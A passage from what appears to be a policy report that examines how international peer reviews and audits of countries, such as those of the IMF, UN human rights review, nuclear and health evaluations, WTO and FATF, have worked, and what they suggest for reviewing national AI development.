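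The Fund asked Argentina for corrections, set deadlines, and in February 2013 issued its first declaration of censure. Argentina introduced a new price index in 2014, but the censure stayed in place. A new government took office at the end of 2015, stopped publishing the old figures, rebuilt the statistics agency and released a new index in June 2016. That November, the Fund lifted the censure and completed its first consultation with Argentina in ten years.

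Almost a decade passed between the first false figures and the end of the dispute. The change of government probably did more to end it than the Fund did, though the Fund's censure gave the new government a clear standard to meet. The Fund was also fortunate that outsiders could check the official figures against shop prices. If a government gave false figures about a secret training run or the test results of an unreleased model, the public would have no equivalent check.

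Other governments don't have their reviews, and the Fund's usual response is to publish their names. Its February 2026 list covers consultations and mandatory financial assessments that were overdue as of December 31, 2025. After a consultation in 2004, Venezuela went without another for more than twenty years. Other members can also object to a review. The Fund planned to send staff to Russia in September 2024, for the first such visit since the full-scale invasion of Ukraine, but postponed the trip after several European governments protested. An AI body whose members include rival powers could expect similar protests, including from countries that would benefit from learning what their rival was doing.

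### Does the advice change what governments do?

It is hard to tell whether IMF surveillance changes policy. If IMF staff advise a government to raise the retirement age and it does so a year later, the finance ministry may have wanted this all along and told the staff so during their visit. The OECD and the country's own economists have probably given the same advice. If the government expected to need a loan, that may have motivated it more than the report did. A researcher would need to know what the government would have done without the consultation, but almost every country has one, so there are few countries for comparison.

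Some IMF staff made the problem worse. According to the IMF Independent Evaluation Office, their analysis before the crisis was sometimes meant to "justify" what the authorities already proposed. If staff recommend what a government already plans to do, the government will seem to follow their advice.

Financial markets offer one way to measure the effect of surveillance. In a 2011 article, Marcel Fratzscher and Julien Reynaud studied how the extra interest that emerging economies pay on their bonds changed when the Fund released its assessments. They found signs that politically influential members, and those with large debts to the Fund, received more favorable treatment. Market reactions can show whether investors learned something from a report, but not whether the government changed its policy. They would be even less useful for AI, because no market prices how well a country controls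 its most capable models.

The Fund also surveys national officials and its own mission chiefs about how useful its advice is. The answers can show whether officials take the discussions seriously, but officials have little reason to tell the Fund that they ignored its advice, and mission chiefs are evaluating their own work. The Fund's definition of traction also combines influence on policy with good dialogue and effective communication, so a country team could do well on the last two without influencing policy.

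IMF staff were urging the United States to reduce its budget deficit before 2007, but the advice has clearly had little effect. In their 2026 report, as Mühleisen recounts, they project that government debt will reach 140 percent of annual output by 2031 and describe this as a growing risk to global stability.

The Chinese case is less clear. In 2006 and 2007 the Fund advised China to make its exchange rate more flexible. China let the renminbi rise, and by 2015 IMF staff no longer considered it undervalued. But the United States had been demanding the same thing, and China had its own reasons to let the currency rise, so nobody can say how much of the change was due to the Fund. IMF staff now consider the renminbi undervalued again.

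Influence is also useful only when the advice is good. Before the crisis, the Fund encouraged India to keep opening its financial markets, and some senior officials partly credit India's slower approach for how well the country came through. Officials in other emerging economies felt the Fund was pushing them to build their foreign currency reserves more slowly, and those reserves later helped them survive. If the Fund had had more influence in 2006, some countries would have been worse off. AI reviewers would be advising on a subject that experts understand less well than banking, so they should probably be more cautious than the Fund about prescribing policy and more willing to admit doubt.

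### The reviews of 2025 and 2026

The IMF Independent Evaluation Office's *IMF Advice on Fiscal Policy* (December 2025) examines advice on taxes, spending and debt. Its chapter on country reviews, *Bilateral Surveillance*, assessed all Article IV reports from 1998 to 2023 and found that staff had come to put more emphasis on countercyclical policy, in which governments support the economy in recessions and save in good times. According to a summary by the Evaluation Cooperation Group, a network of international lenders' evaluation offices, the reports often failed to recommend clearly whether a government should tighten or loosen its budget, or to analyze how the proposed measures would affect the economy. When advice is that vague, nobody can check later whether the government followed it.

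Timing was another problem. The Unassuming Economist's *IMF Fiscal Policy Advice to Advanced Economies* notes that the Fund tended to react to governments' fiscal rules, such as limits on debt, rather than help design them, and by then it had less influence. This would be a serious weakness in AI reviews too, because a team that visits every year or two could easily arrive after a government has written its main AI law.

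The Bretton Woods Project's *IEO's fiscal policy evaluation highlights serious flaws in IMF surveillance* reports that IMF staff generally weighed controlling debt against supporting the economy in advanced economies, but often put budget cuts first in poorer countries. Part of this difference may be justified, because poorer countries usually find it harder to borrow. The organization, which campaigns for reform of the IMF, also highlights the finding that the IMF had tools to identify which households would lose from its proposals but underused them.

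The IMF's executive board was more positive. *The Chair’s Summing Up Independent Evaluation Office* (2025) records that directors broadly agreed the Fund had made significant progress in adapting its fiscal guidance. They also wanted the Fund to work with other institutions where its expertise is limited, such as in the detailed costing of long-term development spending, according to Business Report (2025).

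US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent made different complaints in April 2025. He accused the Fund of spending too much time on climate change, gender and social issues, and called on it to be blunter about countries whose policies distort world trade, above all China. Groups such as the Bretton Woods Project want more of the work that Bessent wants to cut. Both want the Fund to be more candid, though Bessent mainly meant about other countries. The Atlantic Council thought the United States was unlikely to withdraw but expected the White House to seek major concessions from the IMF and the World Bank. An AI review body would depend even more on the United States, which would be its most important subject and probably one of its main funders.

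The Fund answered its critics with the 2026 Comprehensive Surveillance Review. In the IMF's work program for its 2027 financial year, the managing director planned for the review to set priorities for five years and propose principles for handling non-traditional areas. The board concluded the review on September 17, 2026, according to *Memo to Silvana Tenreyro* (McIntire, 2026), a newsletter addressed to the Fund's new chief economist.

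Mühleisen had proposed judging the review by whether the Fund would start repeating its country teams' findings where people would hear them. The 2026 report on the United States describes tariffs as harmful to the country's own economy, and the one on China criticizes its industrial policy. Neither finding appeared in the managing director's main speech before the spring meetings or in the *World Economic Outlook*. The two reports suggest that staff have become more willing to criticize the largest members, although two reports from one year are weak evidence.

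### The case for surveillance

Defenders of surveillance can reasonably argue that critics overlook benefits that don't depend on anyone taking the Fund's advice. Governments, investors and journalists use the Fund's figures, even when they reject its advice. A government that wants to complain about American debt or the Chinese exchange rate can cite an estimate that neither side produced. The regular consultations also give statistics offices a reason to keep their data in order, because they know someone will check the figures each year and ask about the gaps. An AI review could plausibly provide the same benefits.

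Defenders also point to private advice, since a finance minister may drop a bad plan after talking with IMF staff and neither side will want to publicize it. This surely happens sometimes, and the IMF Independent Evaluation Office found that the Swiss authorities valued the staff's frankness about their banks. But the office also had access to the staff's confidential briefings to the board on the world economy. In July 2007, when the American mortgage market was already in trouble, the staff told the board that global growth would remain strong and raised their forecast.

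## What have country reviews without penalties achieved?

Some international bodies review countries but, unlike the IMF, cannot offer loans or impose sanctions. Their reviews cover human rights, nuclear safety, health emergencies and trade. Governments have mostly been willing to take part, but researchers have found much less evidence that the reviews change what governments do.

| Review | Who examines the country | How often | What becomes public |
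|---|---|---|---|
| Universal Periodic Review (human rights) | Other UN member states | About every five years | The reports, the debate, every recommendation and the country's answers |
| Convention on Nuclear Safety | Other parties to the treaty | Every three years | Most national reports, but not the discussion |
| IAEA missions to nuclear regulators | Senior regulators from other countries, with IAEA staff | When the government asks | Usually the mission's report |
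| Joint External Evaluation (health emergencies) | Outside experts together with national officials | When the government volunteers, ideally every four to five years | The report, with scores |
| Trade Policy Review | World Trade Organization (WTO) staff and other members | Every three, five or seven years, depending on the country's share of world trade | The reports, the minutes, and written questions and answers |

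### Human rights: who turns up

The UN created the Universal Periodic Review (UPR) in 2006 along with the Human Rights Council, a body of 47 states. The council's predecessor had lost credibility, partly because governments sought seats on it to protect themselves from criticism. The new review was meant to treat all states alike.

Terman and Voeten (2017) describe the procedure in *The relational politics of shame*. The government submits a report on its own record, and UN bodies and civil society groups can submit information too. At a three-and-a-half-hour meeting, the government then has 70 minutes to speak, and other states share 140 minutes to comment and make recommendations. The government must publicly declare which recommendations it accepts and should report on those at its next review. Only diplomats ask questions, and they rarely raise abuses that were not already known.

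Every state eventually took part in the UN's Universal Periodic Review of human rights during its first 17 years. Israel missed its date in early 2013 but was reviewed later, and until 2025 it was the only country to have failed to appear, according to NDTV's *US Fails To Appear For Its Mandatory UN Human Rights Review*. The United States announced in August 2025 that it would boycott its review, and it sent nobody on November 7. The UN Human Rights Council urged it to cooperate and offered a new date in 2026, according to Northeastern University School of Law's *United States Opts Out of Universal Periodic Review* (2025).

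On November 10, 2026, the United States stayed away from its review again. A State Department spokesperson said the government gives the council "no credibility" and accused it of anti-American rhetoric, according to Naharnet's *UN body agrees to postpone review of US rights record* (2026). CNA's *US skips UN human rights review, drawing criticism* (2026) reports that Washington also argued that taking part would imply support for the council. The council then agreed by consensus to postpone the review until January 2027. Under its rules, it cannot review a country whose representatives are absent.

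Nicaragua presented its report and heard the recommendations, but then stopped cooperating and skipped the session where the council was to adopt the outcome. The council has postponed the adoption three times, according to *Human Rights Council must urgently address persistent non-cooperation with the UPR* (2026), a joint statement published by the International Service for Human Rights (ISHR). In a later article, *US skipping mandatory review requires immediate response from UN Human Rights Council* (2026), ISHR calls on the council's members to scrutinize the United States more closely.

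Critics of the boycott fear that other governments will copy it. Two countries are not yet a trend, and most governments still seem to prefer attending an uncomfortable review in Geneva to missing it. But the boycott reveals a flaw in the rules, because any state can stop its own review by not attending. An AI review would need a rule like the IMF's, which lets staff brief the board on a country that puts off its review. It would also need enough outside evidence to produce a useful report without the government's help.

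### Friends, rivals and whose criticism counts

The council publishes every recommendation and answer, so researchers can study how states treat each other. Terman and Voeten sorted 41,066 recommendations from the first 20 sessions into three levels by how demanding they were. Governments accepted 96 percent of the mildest, which offered praise or asked for something like sharing best practices. They accepted 84 percent of those that asked for general efforts, and 56 percent of those that asked for a specific change in behavior.

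Terman and Voeten then looked at the relationship between the two states, using their votes in the UN General Assembly, military alliances, arms sales and aid. States were more likely to speak at the reviews of countries that voted as they did, but asked less of them. When Tunisia, then a dictatorship, had its review in 2008, more than 50 of the 64 states that spoke congratulated it, and Japan, one of its donors, called it a model of democracy.

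Friendly governments did sometimes criticize each other, and the data include 1,454 recommendations of the most demanding kind from one military ally to another. Governments were more willing to accept criticism from friends. When two recommendations covered the same broad topic and were equally demanding, the reviewed state was about 6 percentage points more likely to accept the one from a state whose UN voting was one standard deviation closer to its own. The difference was 8 points among the most demanding recommendations. Governments were also about 5 points more likely to accept a recommendation from a country that sold them weapons. The results for aid donors were mixed.

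Terman and Voeten's explanation is that a government can dismiss a rival's criticism as hostility, but sees criticism from a friend as a sign that the friendship may suffer. This is plausible, but a simpler possibility is that a friendly government knows which demands the other will accept, or has agreed on the wording with it beforehand. The study's controls for eight broad topics and three levels of severity would not pick up such differences. Accepting a recommendation is also only a promise, and Terman and Voeten acknowledge that their data can't show what governments did afterward.

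If the same pattern held for AI, the United States and China would each dismiss the other's criticism. The United States might take criticism from Britain or South Korea more seriously, but those countries would be tempted to soften it. Reviews by peers are therefore poorly suited to reassuring rivals.

The UN also has committees of independent experts, known as treaty bodies, that examine how states carry out particular human rights treaties. Carraro's *Promoting Compliance with Human Rights* compares how the people involved see these committees and the UPR. They tend to value the committees for accurate information and learning, and the UPR for the pressure it puts on governments. An AI review could combine the two by having experts establish the facts and governments discuss what should follow.

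### Does the human rights review change conduct?

The most frequently cited figure comes from UPR Info, a nonprofit in Geneva that follows the process. Its *Yes, the UPR is delivering results on the ground* (2014) reports that, of more than 11,000 recommendations assessed, about 48 percent had triggered some government action three years after the review. Terman and Voeten cite UPR Info's *Beyond promises* (2014) for the narrower claim that governments had fully or partly carried out 48 percent of the recommendations they had *accepted*, and 19 percent of the others. The two versions can't both be right, because including the rejected recommendations would bring the average below 48 percent.

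As with the IMF's advice, neither version shows that the review caused the action, and the governments themselves supplied some of the information. A fair test would compare countries that had just been reviewed with similar countries that had not.

Schmidt (2025), in *International Monitoring and Domestic Accountability*, uses the timing of reviews to estimate their effect. The council drew lots to decide the order in which it reviewed countries, so a country's date had nothing to do with its record or its government's plans. If governments behave differently around the time of their review, the review is probably the reason.

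Governments were more likely to release political prisoners and to prosecute officials for past abuses, but less likely to set up truth commissions, which investigate and publish what happened under earlier or current rulers. Schmidt found no effect on how far governments respected human rights overall. The changes occurred mostly in countries whose leaders face few legal limits, presumably because those leaders can act quickly. He interprets the results as a sign that governments take steps that look good and avoid those that could expose more wrongdoing.

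This is much stronger evidence than UPR Info's count, although it is a single working paper. The review did a great deal for the released prisoners, but the finding about truth commissions is worrying for AI. A government expecting reviewers might open a safety institute or pass a broad law but delay requiring companies to report accidents, because the reports would give the next reviewers more to criticize. Reviewers could discourage this by giving countries credit for reporting many incidents and asking hard questions of those that report none.

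### Nuclear safety before Fukushima

Governments negotiated the Convention on Nuclear Safety after the 1986 Chernobyl disaster. It took effect in 1996 and now has more than 90 parties. Every three years, each party writes a report on the safety of its civilian nuclear power plants, the others send written questions, and small groups of countries discuss the answers in Vienna. The parties keep these discussions confidential so that regulators will speak openly. The parties can't send inspectors or punish a country that falls short.

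The treaty requires each member to keep its nuclear regulator effectively separate from any organization that promotes nuclear power. Japan joined in the 1990s. By 2008, it had gone through four rounds of review, but its main regulator, the Nuclear and Industrial Safety Agency (NISA), was still part of the ministry responsible for promoting nuclear energy.

A country can also invite the IAEA to send a team for a closer look, as Japan did in 2007. The IAEA's *Integrated Regulatory Review Service (IRRS) to Japan* (2007) reports the results. Ten experts from nine countries, including China and the United States, spent June 25 to 30 in Japan with two IAEA staff members. They read NISA's self-assessment, interviewed its staff and watched an inspection at a power plant. The IAEA describes such a mission as "neither an inspection nor an audit" but a way for regulators to learn from each other.

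The government limited the mission to nuclear power plants, left out radiation protection, and added NISA's work on informing the public.

The report's summary is polite. It praises Japan's legal framework as comprehensive and commends how Japan investigated major events at its plants. It recommends that Japan clarify the division of work between NISA and the Nuclear Safety Commission. It also recommends that NISA pay more attention to human error, plan its staffing, improve its management, and keep its relations with industry frank but formal. The summary does not list NISA's place inside the ministry among the priorities.

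The team also visited the Kashiwazaki-Kariwa plant. About two weeks after the mission ended, an earthquake hit the plant, causing a fire and a small radiation leak. The earthquake was stronger than the plant's designers had allowed for, a warning that Japan had underestimated natural hazards. The IAEA did not publish its report until December.

In March 2011, a tsunami flooded the Fukushima Daiichi plant, and three reactors melted down. The mission could hardly have predicted this, because its job was to review the regulator, not the height of sea walls. But the Japanese parliament's investigation concluded in 2012 that the accident resulted from collusion among the government, the regulators and the plant's operator. A mission of experienced regulators might have been expected to notice that collusion and report it prominently.

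How clearly they did so is debatable. After the accident, another IAEA team told Japan to ensure that its regulator was independent and that roles were clear. According to The Japan Times' *Time to give nuke watchdog teeth* (2011), the agency had given the same advice in 2007. That overstates the 2007 advice, since the team's summary asked Japan to clarify roles but did not make independence a priority. The IAEA's later *Historical Development of the Governmental, Legal and Regulatory Framework for Nuclear Safety* reports that the 2007 mission commended Japan for updating its framework.

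Japan also neglected some of the advice it did receive. Masakazu Shima, a Japanese regulator, said in 2016 that Japan had never acted on the problems with inspections that the 2007 mission had raised, according to the Associated Press's *IAEA: Japan nuclear regulation should improve skills, law* (2016). These missions normally include a follow-up visit to check what the country has done, but Japan had not requested one before the accident.

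### What changed afterward

In September 2012 Japan replaced NISA with the Nuclear Regulation Authority, which is independent of the ministry that promotes nuclear power. An IAEA mission in January 2016 lasted twelve days, about twice as long as the first. The IAEA (2016) reported that the new regulator had shown independence and transparency but needed more technical competence, and the team told Japan to improve its inspections. This time parliament changed the law, in 2017, and a new inspection system began in April 2020, a few months after an IAEA team had returned to check on progress.

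Japan created the new regulator because of the accident rather than the missions' advice. The inspection reform is better evidence that the missions helped, because Japan ignored the problem after the 2007 mission and fixed it after the 2016 one. By 2016, the regulator wanted to change, and the public was paying attention. As with Argentina's statistics, outside reviewers seem to have helped most by giving a government a specific list of things to fix once it had its own reasons to act.

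The treaty itself changed little. In 2013 Switzerland proposed an amendment to strengthen the duty to prevent large releases of radiation, including at existing plants. The United States and others opposed it, and in 2015 the parties settled for a declaration that is not legally binding. The European Union had already gone further with a 2009 directive that requires member states to invite an international review of their nuclear regulators at least every ten years.

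The 2007 mission is a reason to let reviewers of national AI development choose what to examine. Governments can reasonably ask for help with particular problems, but they shouldn't be able to stop a team from examining whether the regulator is too close to the companies it regulates. Follow-up visits should also be automatic, because the governments that ignored the first report are the least likely to ask for one.

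### Health emergencies: why self-reporting was not enough

Under the International Health Regulations, the main treaty on the spread of disease, 196 states and territories must be able to detect, report and respond to outbreaks. They were supposed to reach a basic standard by 2012, but many asked for more time. The World Health Organization (WHO) tracked their progress mainly through questionnaires that governments filled in about themselves.

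In 2014 a WHO review committee recommended adding peer review and voluntary outside evaluations. By then, Ebola was spreading through Guinea, Liberia and Sierra Leone. The epidemic killed more than 11,000 people and exposed how weak some countries' defenses were. The WHO and its partners introduced the Joint External Evaluation in 2016.

The government first scores itself from 1 to 5 on about 50 indicators, such as whether its laboratories can test for important diseases. A team of outside experts then visits for about a week to review the evidence and agree on final scores with the government. More than 100 countries had volunteered by early 2020, including the United States in 2016. The outside experts make it harder for a government to claim that a laboratory works when it doesn't, but the scores are partly negotiated because both sides must agree on them. Many governments used the results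 to write national plans, but often did not find the money to carry them out.

### Did the scores predict anything?

COVID-19 was an unusually direct test of these scores, and the first results were embarrassing. Most of the attention went to a different instrument, the Global Health Security Index, which the Nuclear Threat Initiative and the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security published in October 2019. Their researchers scored 195 countries from public information, without visiting them or agreeing on the scores with their governments. The United States ranked first, then had one of the highest death rates among rich countries.

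Haider and colleagues (2020) compared scores from both instruments with deaths up to July 1, 2020. The two sets of scores agreed closely, but neither predicted how quickly a country detected its first case or how many people died. The share of the population aged 65 or over predicted deaths much better.

That last result points to a flaw in the simplest comparisons. Countries with high scores are mostly rich, and rich countries have older populations, who were far more likely to die of COVID-19. Rich countries also count deaths more completely. Suppose two countries each lose 1,000 people per million, but one records 900 of those deaths and the other only 300. The first will appear to have three times the death rate because its records are more complete.

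Ledesma and colleagues (2023) tried to correct for both problems when they tested the Global Health Security Index. They used estimates of excess deaths, meaning deaths above the number expected in normal times, and adjusted them for each country's age structure. With these corrections, countries with higher scores had lower mortality across a sample of 183 countries in 2020 and 2021. But the association did not appear when they used other estimates that rely more heavily on reported deaths. Several members of the team had also worked on the index. They did not test the Joint External Evaluation, so their result can't be used to defend it.

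A large 2022 study in *The Lancet* also adjusted for age and other differences and still found no meaningful link between preparedness scores, including those from the Joint External Evaluation, and infections or the risk of dying once infected. Countries where people trusted the government and each other had fewer infections. On balance, the early comparisons were biased against the scores, but nobody has shown convincingly that either instrument's scores predict how well a country copes.

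The scores probably measure what they are supposed to measure, but a country can have excellent laboratories and a government that ignores them. A grade for AI safety would have the same weakness if it covered testing institutes and written rules but not whether a government would delay a profitable model that did badly in tests. It would also be harder to validate. COVID-19 struck nearly every country within months, so researchers could compare almost 200 outcomes, but a serious AI accident might happen in one country or affect all of them at once.

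### Trade: frequent reviews for the largest economies

Governments began reviewing each other's trade policies on a trial basis in 1989 and made the system permanent when they founded the WTO in 1995. The four largest traders have a review every three years, the next 16 every five years, and most others every seven. The poorest countries can wait longer.

For each review, the WTO's staff write one report and the government under review writes another. The other members can then send written questions and discuss both reports with the government at a meeting. A large economy can receive well over a thousand questions. Nearly every WTO member has been reviewed at least once.

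WTO members can bring legal disputes against each other, and a country that loses may face retaliation. The WTO agreement states that its country reviews are not meant to be a basis for enforcing obligations or settling disputes. Without such a rule, governments would have their lawyers answer every question in a review. In 1999, when Brazil cited a review of Canada in a case about aircraft subsidies, the panel gave it no weight.

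The rule has not persuaded governments to reveal everything. In their 2024 report on China, WTO staff wrote that China had not supplied enough information for a clear picture of its support for industries such as electric vehicles and aluminum, which was one of its trading partners' main grievances. The reviewers could only point out the gap. Still, other governments learned that a neutral body had asked China for this information and had not received a full answer.

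It is even harder to say whether the reviews change trade policy. They give small countries detailed and fairly neutral descriptions of markets that those countries could not study on their own, and officials in the reviewed country have to explain their policies to each other as they prepare. But there is little quantitative evidence that members lower tariffs or cut subsidies because of a review. The United States and China have been reviewed more often than almost any other member, and the reviews did not prevent their trade war.

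Two of these rules would be useful for AI. A schedule based on an objective measure, such as a country's share of the world's AI computing power, would focus reviews on the countries that matter most without anyone having to accuse a particular country. States could also agree not to use review reports against each other in legal disputes. This protection would be weaker than in trade, because it would be hard to stop national courts or export control officials from reading a published report.

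### Why countries attend but seldom change

Governments participate in these reviews partly because they keep control over what could hurt them most. They choose which human rights recommendations to accept, help set the scope of an IAEA mission, agree to their own health scores, and know that a trade review can't be used against them in a dispute. These protections also make it easier for a government to go through a review without changing anything.

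The reviews have produced a lot of information that would otherwise be missing or scattered, and have probably led to some useful reforms. The best-documented changes are those that a leader could make quickly or that a regulator already wanted. Evidence of change is weakest where a government had more to lose, as with Japan's protection of its nuclear industry or China's support for its manufacturers. Governments that see AI as vital to their security and prosperity would have even more to lose. A review without penalties could still give them comparable facts and help those that want to improve, but it probably wouldn't persuade a leading country to slow down or restrain its own developers.

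## What changes when a bad review costs a country something?

Governments often change their laws faster when a bad review could cost their country money or business. There is much less evidence that banks and companies then behave better. The reviewing bodies usually leave it to banks, foreign regulators and business partners to impose these costs, and these groups have less power over the largest economies.

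### How the FATF grades a country

The G7 countries created the Financial Action Task Force (FATF) in 1989 to fight the laundering of drug money, and its members later extended its work to the financing of terrorism and of weapons of mass destruction. Its standards are 40 recommendations that cover, for example, which crimes a country must punish, how banks must check their customers, and how the authorities can find out who really owns a company. The FATF has about 40 members, but more than 200 countries and territories have committed to the standards, most of them through regional bodies that carry out the same kind of review.

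In a mutual evaluation, experts from other governments first study the country's laws. They then visit for about two weeks to interview police, prosecutors, regulators and banks. They give the country two sets of grades. The 40 grades for *technical compliance*, one for each recommendation, show whether the country has the required laws and powers. The 11 grades for *effectiveness* show whether the system gets results, such as convicting money launderers and confiscating their profits. FATF members debate the draft report before they adopt and publish it.

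A country with enough poor grades normally has at least a year to improve before the FATF decides whether to put it on the grey list, officially called "jurisdictions under increased monitoring". According to FATF (2026), a listed country has committed to an action plan with agreed deadlines. To leave the list, it must complete the plan, and a team then visits to check that the reforms are real.

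The FATF put Monaco on its grey list in June 2024. Two years later it gave preliminary approval to Monaco's reforms, but Monaco still had to pass the FATF's visit (Tanti, 2026, *Monaco clears major hurdle in bid to exit FATF grey list*). The FATF took Monaco off the list on October 30, 2026, along with Bulgaria, Ivory Coast and the Democratic Republic of the Congo, and at the same meeting warned Vietnam about slow reforms (Ghosh and Strohecker, 2026, *FATF removes Bulgaria, Congo, Ivory Coast and Monaco from 'grey list'*).

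The FATF also has a black list, which now contains Iran, North Korea and Myanmar. The FATF asks governments to take countermeasures against Iran and North Korea, and to apply extra checks to business with Myanmar. It asks for neither with grey-listed countries. But on the day of the October changes, the US Treasury's financial crime unit told American banks to consider the FATF's position on listed countries when reviewing their own procedures, according to Newsroom America's *FATF Removes Four Countries From Increased Monitoring List* (2026).

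### Does grey-listing keep money away?

A frequently cited estimate comes from an IMF working paper by Kida and Paetzold (2021), *The Impact of Gray-Listing on Capital Flows*. They used quarterly data from 2000 to 2017 on 81 countries, mostly emerging or developing economies, 28 of which the FATF had grey-listed. Because many other things affect foreign investment, from American interest rates to a country's credit rating, they used a machine-learning method to select the most relevant controls from 2,842 variables.

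The study found that foreign capital inflows were lower by 7.6 percent of quarterly GDP around the time of listing, with a 95 percent confidence interval from about 4.6 to 10.5 percent. Direct investment, such as building a factory, fell by 3.0 percent of quarterly GDP, and purchases of stocks and bonds fell by 2.9 percent. A country that produces $25 billion of goods and services in a quarter would receive $1.9 billion less from abroad in that quarter.

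The estimate is less certain than the confidence interval suggests. Only 0.7 percent of the observations were of countries around the time of a listing. Kida and Paetzold counted three quarters on either side of each listing, and when they counted only one quarter on either side, the estimate fell to 4.8 percent. In addition, the FATF lists countries because they have serious problems, so investors may be reacting to the problems rather than the listing.

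In *Do Warnings Change Behavior?*, Lagarda and Verastegui (2026) tried to isolate the effect of the list by looking for a sudden change when the FATF published its decision. They found a smaller drop in inflows, of 1.3 to 2.6 percent of quarterly GDP depending on the method, or about $325 million to $650 million in the same example. The losses were concentrated in emerging and developing economies. After the FATF removed a country from the list, only 40 to 70 percent of the lost inflows came back.

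Other researchers doubt that there is an effect. The political scientist Julia Morse argued in *Blacklists, Market Enforcement, and the Global Regime to Combat Terrorist Financing* (2019) that international banks move resources away from listed countries, and estimated that their lending there fell by about 15 percent. Case-Ruchala and Nance (2020) repeated the analysis in *FATF blacklists don’t work the way you think they do* and found that missing data had reduced the number of listed countries from 47 to 10. The effect disappeared when they included all 47, but to do so they had to drop the controls for economic conditions, such as inflation and growth. They also found no effect on foreign purchases of stocks and bonds.

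Grey-listing probably costs some emerging economies money, but the newer, smaller estimate is more believable than 7.6 percent. Large banks already consult many competing lists and buy risk profiles of individual customers from specialist companies, so they may learn little from the FATF's decision.

### Why listed countries changed their laws

The evidence on legislation is stronger. In a talk on her book *The Bankers Blacklist*, Morse reported that only about 20 countries had strong laws against financing terrorism in 2009, the year before the FATF introduced the current lists. Six years later, more than 100 did.

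In 2009, none of the countries that the FATF later listed had such a law, compared with about 20 percent of those it never listed. Five years after listing, almost all of the listed countries had a strong law, while an unlisted country had about a 25 percent chance of adopting one in the same period. Morse estimates that listed countries were eight times as likely to adopt one. Germany and Brazil, which the FATF did not list, took longer than some of the listed countries.

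The two groups differed in more than whether they were listed. The FATF often listed countries because they lacked such laws, and their action plans specified exactly what to pass. But the unlisted countries without a strong law had agreed to the same standards, and most were slow to pass one.

Morse attributes the difference largely to banks. In several listed countries, the banking association was the first to warn the government, and it asked for stricter regulation, which banks don't usually do. In the Philippines, foreign bank lending hardly changed when the FATF first put the country on the grey list, but it dropped sharply when the FATF later threatened a more serious listing. Companies that handle money sent home by Filipinos abroad also pressed for reform, because the transfers had become more expensive.

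These results can be true even if Case-Ruchala and Nance are right about the money. A finance minister who expects investors to leave may pass a law to prevent it, without ever learning whether they would have left. An AI review could benefit from the same kind of fear, but probably only while governments and companies believed in the threat.

### Did companies follow the new rules?

A shell company has no real business but can own property and hold a bank account. If the firm that sells it never checks who the buyer is, the police will struggle to find the owner later. FATF standards therefore require countries to make sure authorities can trace a company's real owner.

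Michael Findley, Daniel Nielson and Jason Sharman tested whether the firms that sell these companies follow the rule. In 2010 and 2011 they posed as 21 consultants and approached 3,773 firms around the world by email, 7,146 times in all. They asked what a company would cost and what identity documents they would need. Some of the invented consultants came from countries that should have made a seller more careful.

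Findley, Gullo and colleagues (2022), in *Does Changing the Rules Change Behaviour?*, report that 22 percent of firms' replies offered a company without asking for any identification. Firms were hardly more careful with riskier customers. On average, a buyer would have had to approach more than 25 firms in tax havens to get such an offer, compared with 12 in developing countries and only about 10 in the rich countries of the OECD. Allred, Findley and colleagues, in *Anonymous shell companies*, also found that firms in OECD countries were significantly less compliant.

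The United States did especially badly, although it had done more than almost any other country to spread the identification rule. Most American firms did not answer, probably because they serve only local customers. Of the 660 replies, 274, or more than 40 percent, offered a company without requiring identification.

For years, the United States and other rich countries had pressed the tax havens to tighten their laws, and the pressure seems to have had some effect. Findley and colleagues compared the results with a database of financial laws and found that firms in places with stricter laws followed the rule more often. But differences in the laws accounted for only about 17 percent of the differences in firms' behavior.

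The researchers repeated the experiment in 2020 and 2021 with about 5,400 approaches. Many countries had passed new laws on company ownership since the first round. The share of approaches that led to an offer without identification rose slightly, from 8.7 to 10 percent, and the share that met the full standard fell from 9.7 to 5.6 percent. These results make it hard to argue that ten years of reform had made firms more careful, though they don't prove that firms had become more careless, because the two rounds used different lists of firms.

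### Grading results as well as laws

The FATF's defenders can reply that it has since recognized the problem. After the first experiment, it began grading effectiveness in the evaluation round that started in 2014, and the results were poor. David Lewis, then the FATF's executive secretary, said that "everyone is doing badly" at preventing money laundering. *Estimating Money Launderings Costs* (Nershi 2024) reports that 96 percent of countries fully or largely comply with the FATF's demand that they make money laundering a crime.

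RUSI, a British research institute, found a similar gap between laws and results in countries' grades on the rules against financing weapons of mass destruction. Half the countries had good grades for the relevant law, but half had the lowest grade for results, and only two had the highest. A country can also get a better grade for its laws soon after changing them, but its grades for results stay the same until the next full evaluation.

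Effectiveness grades are harder to give fairly. Nobody knows how much money criminals launder, so evaluators judge from convictions, confiscated assets and examples that the government supplies. Morse says there is still no agreement on what an effective law looks like. AI reviewers would have even less evidence, since a country without a serious accident may have good safeguards or just have been lucky.

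The FATF puts more weight on results in its latest round of evaluations, which will take nearly six years. It adopted the first two reports, on Belgium and Malaysia, in October 2025 (FATF, 2025). Reports on Austria, Italy and Singapore followed in February 2026, and on Canada and Türkiye in June. It is too early to know whether firms in these countries will behave differently.

The new report on the United States is the most revealing so far. In 2021 Congress passed a law requiring companies to tell the Treasury who owns them, and reporting began in January 2024. AMLP Forum's *fatf publishes follow up report analysing the united states progress* notes that the FATF then raised the country's grade for its rules on company ownership. The Treasury exempted American companies in March 2025 and made the exemption permanent in August 2026, according to Morrison Foerster's *FinCEN Ends Beneficial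 Ownership Reporting Requirements for U.S. Companies* (2026).

FATF evaluators visited the United States in March 2026, between the two decisions. According to Pycraft's *FATF US evaluation 2026* (2026), they gave it the lowest grade for results on ownership transparency and put it in "enhanced follow-up", which requires it to report back more often. They also criticized weak regulation of professionals outside the financial sector, according to PYMNTS's *Global Watchdog FATF Presses US on Corporate Transparency Gaps* (2026).

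The FATF did not put the United States on the grey list. This was not necessarily favoritism, because a country normally qualifies only if it gets poor grades in many areas. But the Treasury evidently did not expect the evaluators' report to do the country much harm, since it dropped a central part of the country's reforms a year before they came and made the change permanent after they left.

No G7 country has ever been on the grey list. Insight Threat Intelligence's *Greylisted and Red Flags* counted only three listed places in the Global North in 2025: Bulgaria, Monaco and the British Virgin Islands. Some FATF members have spent time on the list, including Türkiye, Iceland and South Africa. Russia is not on the black list, although the FATF suspended its membership in 2023 because of the war in Ukraine.

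### Aviation: when other countries restrict the flights

The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), a UN agency, began compulsory safety audits of its member states in 1999. Its auditors check whether a government has the laws, inspectors and procedures to oversee its airlines, but don't inspect the airlines themselves. At first the public saw almost none of the results. In 2006 governments agreed that ICAO should publish them and name any country that had not consented to publication by March 2008. ICAO now publishes scores and warnings of "significant safety concerns".

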